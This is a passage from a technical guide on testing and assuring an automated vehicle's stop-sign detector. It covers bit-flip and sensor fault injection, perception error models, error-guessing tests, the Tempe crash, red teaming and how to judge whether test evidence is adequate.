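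Number formats differ in how vulnerable they are to bit flips. Two flips in one weight lowered a video model's overall score by 3.1% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, but by 1.8% in the 32-bit format. Each format has one top exponent bit, and two random flips are about twice as likely to hit it among 16 bits as among 32. The score fell by 1.2% in float16, another 16-bit format, which has only five exponent bits. Coverage measured in one format therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

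Average scores also hide serious failures in these models. Faults lowered the three video models' overall scores by at most 3.7%. But Coalson and colleagues inspected 150 videos for each fault type and found major changes or severe distortion in 28% of those with a memory fault and 7% of those with a computational fault. The stop-sign detector's mean average precision under faults could hide a similar problem.

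The timing of a fault matters in language models, which produce their answer one token at a time. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds that they are highly sensitive to computational faults while generating the first token, whereas a corrupted weight causes damage throughout the answer. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault. A range check doesn't test which language the output is in, so it would detect this switch only if some activation also left its range.

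Detection results from older image networks may not carry over either. *BARE-AI*'s mechanism, which reads performance monitors built into the chip, detected more than 97% of small random faults in convolutional networks (the type Geissler and colleagues tested), but 93% in a vision transformer and 74% in BERT-Large, a language model. Coalson and colleagues consider range limits promising for video transformers but expect them to need careful tuning for each architecture. A developer who replaces the stop-sign detector's network with a transformer should therefore record new limits and repeat the campaign, even if the range check's code stays the same.

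## Fault injection in sensors, interfaces and the whole system

When one component misses a stop sign, the rest of the vehicle may still prevent harm. The tracking database can bridge a few missed frames, the map cross-check can request braking anyway, and a fallback can stop the car. To test this, engineers inject a fault at one point and let the rest of the system respond. The test runs in a closed loop, so the car's braking changes what the camera records next. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, point out that fault injection on the finished system lets engineers follow a fault from one part to the others.

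The same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it occurs. *The missing link* treats missing a vehicle close to the car as potentially hazardous and missing a distant one as possibly benign. Missing a stop sign at 50 metres, just before the car has to brake, matters more than missing it at 10 metres, when the car has almost stopped, as long as the software doesn't release the brakes.

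### Faults in the camera image

A program can imitate a camera fault by altering each frame before pre-processing. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes such a campaign in the CARLA driving simulator, with 17 failure configurations and a fault-free one. Each configuration was run 150 times, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run failed if the car collided or ran out of time. A car that stopped safely and stayed there would therefore count as a failure, so a safety argument needs separate figures for collisions and timeouts.

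Injected faults can be crude or detailed. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) imitates mud on the camera of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, with dark circles 5 to 50 pixels in radius. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers a wider range, including a cracked lens with or without condensation, dirt on the protective window, leftover lens distortion, and a frame whose lower half never arrives. Its toolkit records the fault, its severity and the random seeds for every frame, so an assessor can regenerate any corrupted frame from the clean one.

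Dead pixels show why the position of a fault matters as well as its size. The image-quality check in the running example rejects frames with more than 50 dead pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide covers about 73 pixels at 80 metres. A cluster of 50 dead pixels could hide two thirds of the sign, and the check would still accept the frame. A test that scatters dead pixels at random would almost never reveal this, so it should also place clusters where distant signs usually appear.

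A frozen frame is harder for the check to catch, because the repeated image may be sharp and well lit. If the camera freezes just before a sign comes into view, the detector keeps reporting that there is no sign, which is correct for the image it receives. The vehicle needs a different mechanism to detect a frozen frame, such as a frame counter or a comparison of successive images. The test must also freeze the image while the car is waiting at a junction, when successive frames are nearly identical even if the camera is working.

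### Delayed and lost messages

The detector sends its results to the decision component as messages, which can arrive late, altered or not at all. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) define eight faults for a sensor signal. In the table, *h*(*t*) is the healthy value at time *t*, and the last column applies the faults to the reported distance to a stop sign.

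| Fault | Faulty signal | Effect on the reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | *g* · *h*(*t*) | With *g* = 1.1, a sign at 50 m appears at 55 m |
| Offset | *h*(*t*) + *b* | Every sign appears *b* metres too far away |
| Stuck-at | *b* | The distance stays the same as the car approaches |
| Delay | *h*(*t* − τ) | At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.5 s adds 7 m |
| Noise | *h*(*t*) + *n*(*t*) | The sign jumps back and forth |
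| Packet loss | *h*(*t*) with probability *p*, otherwise zero or undefined | Some values are missing |
| Drift | *h*(*t*) + *d*(*t*) | The error grows slowly |
| Spike | *h*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) | The distance is briefly far off |

In the row on packet loss, "zero or undefined" covers two faults, and the developer should inject both because their consequences differ. If the software replaces a lost message with an empty list, the decision component treats the road as having no stop sign. If it marks the message as missing, the decision component can keep the last known sign and slow down.

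Abboush and colleagues use a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects a real control computer to a simulated vehicle in real time. In one test, they delayed the accelerator pedal signal. The system tolerated the delay for the first 120 seconds of the driving cycle, but the engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. A test that injects a fault at only one moment can therefore miss the failure.

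### Missed, false and displaced objects

Engineers can also bypass the camera and alter the detector's output directly. *PEM* (2023) calls a model of such errors a perception error model. It replaces both the sensors and the perception software, and produces the list of objects they would have output. This method needs no realistic images, and the same test works with any detector.

Errors in the list differ in their effects. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with objects that appear further away or faster than they are, because in both cases the vehicle may judge an unsafe situation to be safe. A stop sign reported 5 metres too far away makes the car stop 5 metres late unless the estimate improves during the approach. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) gives about 1 metre, half the width of a lane, as the position error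 at which a vehicle may assign an object to the wrong lane. It treats errors that only cause unnecessary braking as a comfort issue, which is too lenient when there is traffic behind the car.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of six kinds of output error, which they call hallucinations. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights, while five vehicles with right of way drove along the street at up to 54 km/h. The car's control software predicted when the junction would be free and adjusted the car's speed to cross in a gap. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

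The odds of a collision (collisions divided by runs without one) were 3.09 times as high with the injection software switched on. The regression implies collisions in about 1.3% of the baseline runs and 3.9% of the runs with it on.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
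| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Wrong distance | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but its interval runs from 0.20 to 1.55, so a 50% increase is still possible.

The ranking of the errors is specific to this junction. Rotating all positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no rotation to the left changed them significantly. Hiding the third vehicle, or inserting a phantom in its place, lowered the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. A developer can reuse the method for stop signs but has to measure the effects again.

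These odds also understate the danger of an error that is present. For permanent errors, the software decided once per run whether to inject an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 82% of those runs contained no error. If these error-free runs had collisions as rarely as the baseline runs, about a fifth of the runs with a permanent error must have ended in a collision.

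The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. In the runs set up for permanent errors, the average closest distance to another vehicle was 1.73 metres below the baseline of 8.62 metres. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is impossible because it exceeds the baseline. Something else, perhaps a difference between the two set-ups, must explain at least part of the reduction. The collision figures are more credible, because the odds of a collision did not rise at injection probabilities of 1% and 5% but reached 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults were activated. A control run with the injection software switched on but changing nothing would also help.

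### Disabling the safety mechanism

A vehicle may stop safely after a fault even if the mechanism under test contributed nothing, so engineers should repeat a sample of the fault runs with that mechanism switched off. Suppose the vehicle stops correctly in 198 of 200 approaches with darkened frames, and in 197 of 200 when engineers repeat them without the image-quality check. The map cross-check was probably responsible for the stops, and the result is hardly evidence for the image-quality check.

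Safety mechanisms can also fail. A range check stuck at "no alarm" causes no trouble until a bit flip corrupts a weight, perhaps months later. ISO 26262 calls such an undetected defect a latent fault. To test for it, engineers fix the alarm signal at "no alarm" and check whether the vehicle's self-test detects the fault, for example by feeding the range check a value known to be out of range. They then inject a weight fault as well, to see what happens if the self-test runs too late.

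An alarm stuck at "on" may prevent the car from driving, which is safe in a garage but not on a motorway. If the software reloads the weights after every alarm, the detector may spend all its time reloading. The test should confirm that after a set number of attempts, the software brings the car to a safe stop instead of reloading again.

A switch that disables a mechanism is a hazard if it remains in the production software. The developer can either put the switch in the test rig instead of the component or show that the released version ignores it.

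### Removing a visible stop sign

The following test measures how long the detector can miss a sign before the car can no longer stop in time. The car drives at 50 km/h and receives 30 frames a second, so it moves 0.46 metres per frame. As before, it needs 46 metres to stop with comfortable braking at 3 m/s². Suppose the tracking database confirms a sign after five consecutive detections and, like the tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, drops it after nine consecutive misses. The car starts braking as late as it comfortably can.

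Engineers choose an approach to the sign on which the detector sees it in every frame, and switch off the map cross-check. They first run the injection program without removing anything, to confirm that the car stops at the line. Then they delete the sign from the detector's output for one frame, two frames, four frames and so on. Once a run fails, they test frame counts between the last pass and the first failure to narrow down the limit.

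If frame 1 shows the sign at 80 metres, a braking request must come by frame 74 to be early enough. After a gap of *k* frames at the start, the database confirms the sign in frame *k* + 5. The longest gap that still leaves time for the request is therefore 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds.

A gap that begins later can be far more dangerous. Suppose the database has confirmed the sign, and the detector then misses it in frames 66 to 74, starting about 50 metres away. After the ninth miss, the database deletes the sign, just when the car should brake. The database confirms the sign again in frame 79, and if the car then brakes comfortably, it stops about 2 metres past the line.

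| Start of the gap | Longest tolerable gap, braking at 3 m/s² | Longest tolerable gap, braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| First frame within 80 m | 69 frames (2.3 s) | 104 frames (3.5 s) |
| Worst moment after the sign was confirmed | 8 frames (0.27 s) | 39 frames (1.3 s) |

Engineers therefore have to vary the frame at which a gap starts as well as its length. A test that always began at 80 metres would give a limit more than eight times too high. They should also start some gaps during braking, to see whether the car releases the brakes.

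Dropping an object after nine misses makes sense for a car, which may have driven away, but a stop sign doesn't move. The database could instead keep a confirmed sign until the vehicle has passed it. It would then also keep false signs for longer, so the developer would have to repeat the tests for unnecessary stops.

With the map cross-check switched on again, the car should stop however long the gap lasts, provided the map shows the sign. If the car stops with the cross-check and fails to stop without it, the two runs are good evidence that the cross-check works. Further evidence comes from simulations with other speeds, slopes, road surfaces and sign positions, because repeating an identical simulation will give the same result.

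### Reaction time in the closed loop

The developer also has to compare the measured reaction time with the time available, which is 2.4 seconds at 50 km/h for a fault that blinds the detector at 80 metres. Suppose the fault is a corrupted weight. The range check raises an alarm after 0.1 seconds, the software takes 0.6 seconds to reload the weights, and five new detections take 0.17 seconds. The total is 0.87 seconds, well within the 2.4 seconds available.

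At 60 km/h, only about 1.0 second is available. The same reaction still fits within that time, but a message delay of 0.29 seconds makes it too late. Each part would pass a separate test, so only a test that combines the corrupted weight with the delay reveals the problem.

The calculation also assumes that the brakes take effect within one second of the request. Engineers should measure the delay on the real hardware, from the injected fault to the actual deceleration. Some simulators stop their clock while the detector computes, which makes a slow detector look instantaneous.

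### Completed tasks with safety violations

A car that stops at the line may still have braked so hard that the car behind hit it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, studied this difference between completing a task and completing it safely in simulated two-armed robots. The robots had six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other, and two learned control policies. The researchers used eight kinds of fault:

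- hiding an object from the camera
- deleting the target from an instruction
- swapping the roles of objects or arms in an instruction
- moving an object
- changing its friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying one arm
- releasing an object too early or too late during a handover

The whole study comprised 14,728 test and replay records. In the first experiment, the researchers ran 1,600 tests with faults, 1,600 controls in which the injection changed nothing, and 1,600 exact replays. They checked the simulator's records to confirm that each fault had taken effect. Of the 1,600 faulty runs, 699 (44%) violated a safety rule, 531 encountered the intended danger without violating a rule, and 370 only failed the task. All the replays reproduced the original behaviour.

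None of the controls counted as a safety failure, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the study only counts safety failures that follow exposure to the injected danger. A robot that dropped a block without any fault might not count. Five very different faults also produced almost the same number of violations, 67 or 68 in 200 runs each, so some of these violations might have happened without the faults. Applying the same safety rules to the controls, regardless of exposure, would show how many.

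In a later comparison, 82 of 515 valid runs completed the task despite a violation. In one such case, the researchers changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released the object in the wrong place, then carried on until the simulator reported success. A test that checked only the final position would have missed the error.

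The study also compared EAST's systematic selection of tests with random selection from valid faults. EAST covered all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault in every repetition, while random selection covered 59 to 63. But random selection found 39 distinct failure patterns, and EAST found 27. A developer who needs to show coverage and also find unexpected failures should divide the test runs between the two methods.

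### Fault tests generated by language models

Even for a short approach to a stop sign, there are thousands of combinations of fault, duration and starting frame. Farooqui and Sangchoolie consider exhaustive fault injection impractical and propose using formal models of the system to find the critical faults. In their early experiments with a traffic simulator, however, the number of possible states grew too large, and attempts to learn a model of the faulty system often did not finish.

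Abboush and colleagues tried language models instead. They started with 134 written safety requirements, 97 for sensors and 37 for actuators. The best model, GPT-4o, sorted them into these two groups with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88%. For each sensor requirement, the models then chose which of five sensors should receive a fault. GPT-4o chose correctly for 93 of the 97, with an F1 score of 97.5%.

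This usefully saves clerical work, but the task was narrow. For example, the right answer for a requirement about uncertain speed data was the speed sensor. The test engineer, not the model, decided when the fault should occur, although the delayed pedal signal showed how much the timing matters. The scores measure agreement with the expected answers, not how many defects the generated tests would find.

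In the stop-sign test, a model of this kind could propose deleting the detector's output, but it would not have found the right timing, frames 66 to 74. Newer models may do better. A developer could measure this by asking them for complete tests, including the timing, and counting how many known weaknesses the tests expose.

### Whether a simulated fault acts like the real one

To show that a simulated fault is realistic, the developer has to produce real faults for comparison. For dirt, engineers can drive past the same signs on a test track with a clean camera and again with mud on its window. They then add simulated mud to the clean recordings and compare these with the recordings made through real mud. In both sets, the detector should miss the sign for similar lengths of time at similar distances, and the image-quality check should raise the alarm equally often. The images needn't match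 pixel by pixel.

The developer should decide beforehand how far simulated results may differ from real ones, then adjust the simulation using some kinds of mud and keep the others for a final comparison. If real mud causes a gap of nine frames or more in 12 of 60 approaches but simulated mud does so in only 3, the simulation is too mild, and passing a test with it proves little about performance on muddy roads.

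Making the simulated dirt worse than real dirt gives a cautious result for the detector, which has to cope with a harder image, but an optimistic one for the image-quality check, because a thick black circle is easier to notice than a thin film. Real mud on the window is also out of focus and partly transparent, unlike a sharp dark circle. The check needs tests with faint dirt that is just bad enough to hide a sign.

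Faults at other points are easier to validate. Deleting a message in software has the same effect on the receiver as losing it on the cable, provided the receiver gets the same error code. Deleting a sign from the detector's output is realistic because the decision component receives the same input whatever the reason the sign is missing. The car's response still depends on the simulated brakes and tyres, so engineers should repeat some of the runs on a track, including those closest to the limit.

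If the developer can't show that simulated mud acts like real mud, the tests on the detector's output still support the narrower claim that the car tolerates any gap of up to eight frames. The developer then needs recordings from dirty cameras to measure how often longer gaps occur. Without them, the developer can still use the simulated images to find weaknesses, but not to claim a failure rate. The vehicle then needs another measure against dirt, such as a washer with a sensor that confirms the window is clean, or the operational design domain has to exclude driving with a dirty camera.

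Tian and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold for physical robots, because they ran every test in simulation, and contact forces, sensors and timing can differ on real machines. Their 44% applies only to simulated robots under selected faults, so a manufacturer can't use it as the failure rate of a physical robot.

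## Error-guessing tests

In error guessing, testers choose cases where experience or expert judgement suggests that the system will fail. For example, they might test a stop-sign detector on faded signs, which it can miss even when its hardware is healthy and its code is correct. Fault injection won't reveal this weakness, because nothing is broken, and a performance test reveals it only if the test data happen to include enough faded signs.

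### How error guessing differs from other methods

Some people are good at finding errors in programs without following any particular method. In *The Art of Software Testing* (2011), Myers, Sandler and Badgett suggest that these people guess, often subconsciously, which errors a program is likely to contain and then write tests to expose them. They give no fixed procedure because they consider the process largely intuitive, but they recommend listing error-prone situations. For a routine that sorts a list, these might include an empty list, a list with one entry, a list whose entries are all equal, and a list already in order. They also recommend looking for assumptions that the programmer made when reading the specification, including assumptions about things its writer left out because they seemed too obvious.

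ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 (*Software and systems engineering*, 2021) lists error guessing as its only experience-based technique and classes random, requirements-based and boundary tests as specification-based. According to ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the specification on testing AI, testers can apply the techniques in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 to AI systems and their components.

| Method | How the tester picks a case for the stop-sign detector | What a series of passes can support |
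|---|---|---|
| Random test | Draws approaches by chance from a defined set | A bound on the failure rate for that set |
| Requirements-based test | Builds a case from a written requirement, such as the 80 metres in SR1 | The requirement holds in the tested cases |
| Boundary test | Picks frames just below, at and just above the brightness limit *L* | The image-quality check switches at the right value |
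| Error-guessing test | Picks a faded sign because an earlier detector missed faded signs | The suspected weakness did not appear in the tested cases |

*The Art of Software Testing* places error guessing fourth in a five-step strategy, after tests of input combinations, boundary values and equivalence classes. The fifth step is to check how much of the program's logic the tests have covered. This order suits the image-quality check, which is conventional code. For the neural network, equivalence classes are less reliable and code coverage is almost uninformative, so testing has to rely more on error guessing.

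### Where guesses come from

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) syllabus *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) bases error guessing on three kinds of knowledge: how the application has worked in the past, which errors its developers tend to make, and how similar applications have failed. It also describes fault attacks, in which the tester creates or acquires a list of possible errors, defects and failures and then designs tests to expose them. A written list makes the method easier to repeat, because colleagues can inspect it and add to it.

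The BSI use case contains useful material for such a list. Hawkins starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, so the truck's failure reports would be an obvious source. The training images come from German roads, although the vehicle is meant for Britain. Hawkins removes the German signs that don't apply in Britain, but most signs stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, so the network may still have learned to expect them on the right.

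Experts make better guesses if the tester asks them about particular events, such as the last time a system overlooked a sign. Interviewing them separately before they meet as a group also helps keep the first person to speak from steering the others.

A more systematic source is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts combine each property of a system with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of" and "reverse", and ask what could go wrong. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to computer vision, covering light sources, the air between object and camera, the objects, the camera and the algorithm. Its checklist contains more than 900 hazards. For a stop sign, "more" might suggest two signs on one post, "part of" a branch that hides the lower half, and "reverse" the back of a sign that faces oncoming traffic.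 Analysts can therefore use the guide words to guess at conditions in which nobody has yet seen a system fail.

Programming mistakes are another source of ideas for error-guessing tests. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) examined 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the faults into five main groups: the model, its inputs and internal data, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the software library. They then surveyed another 21 developers. For 13 of the 15 fault categories in the survey, at least half of these developers had experienced such a fault.

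Many such faults crash the program or reduce accuracy everywhere, so ordinary tests find them quickly. Error guessing is more useful for faults that matter only in some conditions. For example, the vehicle's software might shrink images with a different method than the training software used. This would hardly affect a nearby sign, but it could blur a sign at 80 metres, which is only about nine pixels wide with the camera assumed earlier.

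A list of 900 hazards is too long to test in full, so the developer has to rank the entries by risk. ISTQB advises testers to keep checklists from growing too long and to update them regularly, because some entries become less effective as developers learn to avoid the errors. If developers have trained a learned component on the images it failed on, testers need new images to test the same guess again.

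### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. At roughly 70 km/h, the car would cover about 110 metres in that time. It would have needed about 80 metres to stop, with the delay and braking assumed for the stop-sign example.

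According to the report, the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The system kept detecting Herzberg, but for these reasons it did not correctly predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because of false alarms.

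The board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks at Uber's self-driving division as one of the contributing factors. The missing assumption about pedestrians was therefore one of several causes.

Fault injection would probably not have revealed this weakness, because the sensors detected her and the software worked as designed. But many city drivers could have suggested a test in which a person crosses a dark road away from a crosswalk. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the system's designers might have left that test out of a guess list they wrote alone, because they shared the assumption. People from outside the design team should therefore contribute to the list.

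The crash also suggests a possible error to test for in the stop-sign detector. Suppose the detector labels a faded sign correctly for four frames, labels it "no entry" in the fifth, and repeats this pattern. It is right in 80% of the frames, but a tracking database that requires five consecutive correct detections never confirms the sign.

### A procedure, applied to fog and hidden signs

A hit is a test in which the predicted failure occurs. The following procedure makes hits easier to interpret and repeat:

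1. Collect suspected weaknesses from incidents, earlier systems, expert interviews and defect lists, and note the source of each.
2. Write each one as a hypothesis that names the cause and predicts the failure.
3. Build the test, along with a control that leaves out only the suspected cause.
4. Record every result, including the tests without a hit.
5. Describe each hit as a class of conditions, and measure the failure rate in that class with new data.

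The experts in the BSI use case suggested fog with a partly hidden sign in low light because such combinations are hard for human drivers or had caused problems for earlier autonomous systems. Experience with earlier systems is probably the better guide, because a human driver may recognise a half-hidden stop sign from the layout of the junction, while the network may depend on the sign's outline or colour.

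A testable hypothesis might be that the detector copes with each condition alone, but that together they leave too little information, because fog weakens the sign's contrast, a branch hides part of its outline and low light adds noise. To test this, the team can prepare eight versions of the same 60 approaches, one for each combination of the three conditions. The results below are invented.

| Conditions added | Signs missed out of 60 |
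|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Fog | 2 |
| Partly hidden sign | 3 |
| Low light | 1 |
| Fog and partly hidden sign | 6 |
| Fog and low light | 4 |
| Partly hidden sign and low light | 5 |
| All three | 31 |

If each condition caused misses independently, the detector would miss about six signs with all three present. It misses 31, which supports the hypothesis that the combination is the problem. If the team had tested only all three conditions together, it couldn't have ruled out fog alone as the cause. Hawkins reports no separate result for the experts' combination, so we can't tell from the use case whether their guess was right.

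Altered photographs can cause detection failures that would not occur in real scenes. For example, a branch pasted into a foggy picture may have unnaturally sharp edges, and the detector may react to those. The team should reproduce at least some of the misses with real recordings before concluding that the vehicle has this weakness.

The developer next needs to find out how far the weakness extends. Hawkins's list of conditions has three levels of fog above "none", two levels of obscuration and one level of darkness. Combined with every level of rain, glare and damage, these make up 288 of the 1,728 combinations. Further tests may show that the detector fails only when a branch hides half of the sign, which would halve the class. The developer can collect new approaches that represent this class and measure its miss rate as in any other performance test. If the class made up 0.1% of approaches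 in use and the detector missed half of its signs, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the overall miss rate, half of the 0.1% limit used earlier. The developer could retrain the detector, exclude the class from the operational design domain, or add a safety mechanism that detects these conditions.

Testers who work by intuition often keep poor records. TMAP's *Error Guessing (EG)*, a guide for software testers, calls this the method's main downside. Without a record, the developer may be unable to investigate a failure, and the tester can't check the fix or repeat the test after later changes. For the detector, the record should include the original frames, the versions of the model and software, and the settings used to alter the images, including any random seeds.

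### Five more guesses for the stop-sign detector

The five guesses below come from the German training data, the Tempe crash and the design of the mechanisms themselves.

| Guess | Suspected cause | Mechanism tested | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses signs on the left of the road | Most signs in the German training images stand on the right | Input monitor | The detector misses a sign and the monitor raises no alarm |
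| The image-quality check accepts night frames in which the sign is too dark | Oncoming headlights raise the average brightness above *L* | Image-quality check | The check accepts the frame and the detector misses the sign |
| The system never confirms a faded stop sign | The label alternates between "stop" and "no entry" | Confirmation over several frames | The car receives no braking request in time |
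| The car stops just outside a tunnel | Sudden bright light pushes activations beyond their recorded limits | Range check | Repeated false alarms trigger a safe stop |
| The car brakes for a picture of a stop sign on the van ahead | The picture stays in view, and the map cannot rule out a temporary sign | Map cross-check | The car brakes for the picture |

The first guess has two parts, one about the detector and one about the input monitor, and the tester should record them separately. If the detector misses signs on the left but the monitor flags those frames, the guess about the detector was right and the monitor worked. If the detector finds the signs, the test doesn't show whether the monitor can catch misses.

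The tracking database could reject the picture on the van by checking whether its distance changes. A real sign comes closer with each frame, while a picture on a van moving at the same speed as the car stays at the same distance. The developer would then have to test the new rule with real signs, because noisy distance estimates could make it reject a real sign too.

### Comparisons with systematic testing

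Experiments on exploratory testing, which is closely related to error guessing, give some idea of how well experience-based methods work. Exploratory testers design, run and evaluate tests at the same time, using what they learn from one test to choose the next. ISTQB also recommends exploratory testing as a complement to more formal techniques.

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007), in *Defect Detection Efficiency*, had 79 advanced software engineering students test an open-source program. Each student worked for 90 minutes with test cases designed in advance and for 90 minutes without them, which is called exploratory testing. Neither method found significantly more defects, but the prepared test cases led to more false defect reports. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, ran similar 90-minute sessions with 24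 practitioners and 46 students. Exploratory testing found significantly more defects, while the number of false reports did not differ significantly.

These results are good evidence that testers can find many defects without prepared test cases. They are weaker evidence that testers could do the same for the stop-sign detector, because both experiments used conventional software and measured what people could find in 90 minutes. A tester can see many of a text-based program's functions in that time, but a detector may fail only in weather that occurs on a few days a year.

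*CV-HAZOP* provides evidence more closely related to the detector. Zendel and colleagues tested six stereo-matching algorithms, which estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras. The algorithms performed worse than their average in the parts of the images that contained hazards from the checklist. The checklist therefore identified inputs that are difficult for computer vision, but the test did not compare it with other ways of finding them. The study of simulated robots described earlier does not make this comparison either, because it compared random with systematic selection of faults.

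A developer can make the comparison by testing the detector on, say, 500 approaches chosen from the guess list and 500 drawn at random from recorded drives. The number of distinct causes of failure matters more than the number of missed signs, because a single cause can produce hundreds of misses. If the random approaches reveal causes missing from the guess list, the team should add them and ask why nobody thought of them.

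### Red teaming

In red teaming, a group of people act as an opponent and try to make a system fail or cause harm. Like error guessing, it relies on the testers' experience. But red teams usually consider deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and they adapt each attempt to the result of the previous one. A red team for the stop-sign detector might put stickers on a sign, shine a light at the camera or carry a printed sign along the pavement. If a sticker has little effect, the team tries another size or position.

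The session-based approach that ISTQB describes for exploratory testing also suits error guessing. The team works for a fixed time towards written objectives, records what it does and finds, and then discusses the results with those who need them. For a safety argument, the record should also state what the team knew about the system and what equipment it had. If a team with a roll of tape fails to fool the detector in two days, that is weak evidence that the detector would withstand an attacker who has a copy of the network and a month to prepare.

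ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, describes a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, as technology-agnostic guidance for red-teaming assessments of AI systems. This description does not show whether Part 7 has been published, so a developer who wants to cite it should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue. Red teaming is also common for language models, where testers mostly attack through text.

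### Interpreting hits and passes

A hit with a real sign and an unaltered recording proves that the detector can fail in those conditions. It may not prove the suspected cause, so the procedure includes a control. The hit's effect on the safety argument depends on the claim. One missed frame does not refute SR1, but the claim about the map cross-check is refuted if even one real sign is discarded.

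Error-guessing tests that find no failures do not establish a failure rate, because the testers did not draw the cases at random from actual use. A run of 2,995 cases without a miss would support a miss rate below 0.1% if the detector were at least as likely to fail on those cases as on ordinary ones. This may not hold even though the testers chose cases that people expected to be difficult, because the detector may fail on different ones. It could handle every foggy scene on the list and still miss signs in front of a red brick wall on a clear day.

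ISO/IEC/IEEE includes error guessing in its clauses on test coverage, but high coverage does not show that the list of guesses is complete. A team that has tested all 40 guesses on its list has full coverage, even if the list omits the most dangerous condition.

Error-guessing tests that find no failure can still support the narrower claim that a particular weakness did not appear in the tested conditions. This evidence is stronger if the team has shown that the test can reveal the weakness. For example, the team can run the faded-sign test on an earlier version of the detector that is known to miss faded signs. If the old version also passes, the test signs were probably not faded enough, and the new version's pass is weak evidence.

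Two teams working separately can also estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, six of which the first team also found. If the teams search independently and every weakness is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious weaknesses and overlook the same unusual ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the developer should expect more than four.

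## Judging whether the evidence is adequate

A test result can be correct and still be poor evidence. If the detector finds all 2,995 stop signs in a test but every sign stood in sunshine, the result hardly supports a claim about detecting signs in rain. Assessors have to notice such gaps mostly from documents. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that assessors review the developers' case without redoing the work, although they may commission independent analyses.

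### Five questions for each result

1. Does the result bear on the claim?
2. Does it cover the conditions that the claim states?
3. Did people independent of the developers produce it?
4. Can the assessor trust the tools and the labels?
5. How much uncertainty remains?

A result bears on a claim if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express this with a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good:

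log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

The numerator is the probability of the result *E* if the claim *C* is true, and the denominator is its probability if *C* is false. When the two are equal, the measure is zero and the result is irrelevant to the claim, however many tests produced it. In the earlier test with 2,995 signs, the chance of a perfect score was 5% for a detector at the limit of one miss in 1,000 signs, 22% for one with half that miss rate, and less than one in a million for one that misses one sign in 200. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against a bad detector, but it favours a detector at half the limit over one at the limit by a factor of only about 4.5.

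Independence is easier to document than to judge. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, criticise a published checklist for hazard logs. Its criteria are that the verifier and the log's developer are different people, that a manager can confirm this, that attendance records exist, and that there is information on competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get the top score, because the information on competence only has to exist, whatever it shows. The assessor should also ask what the independent team was able to find.

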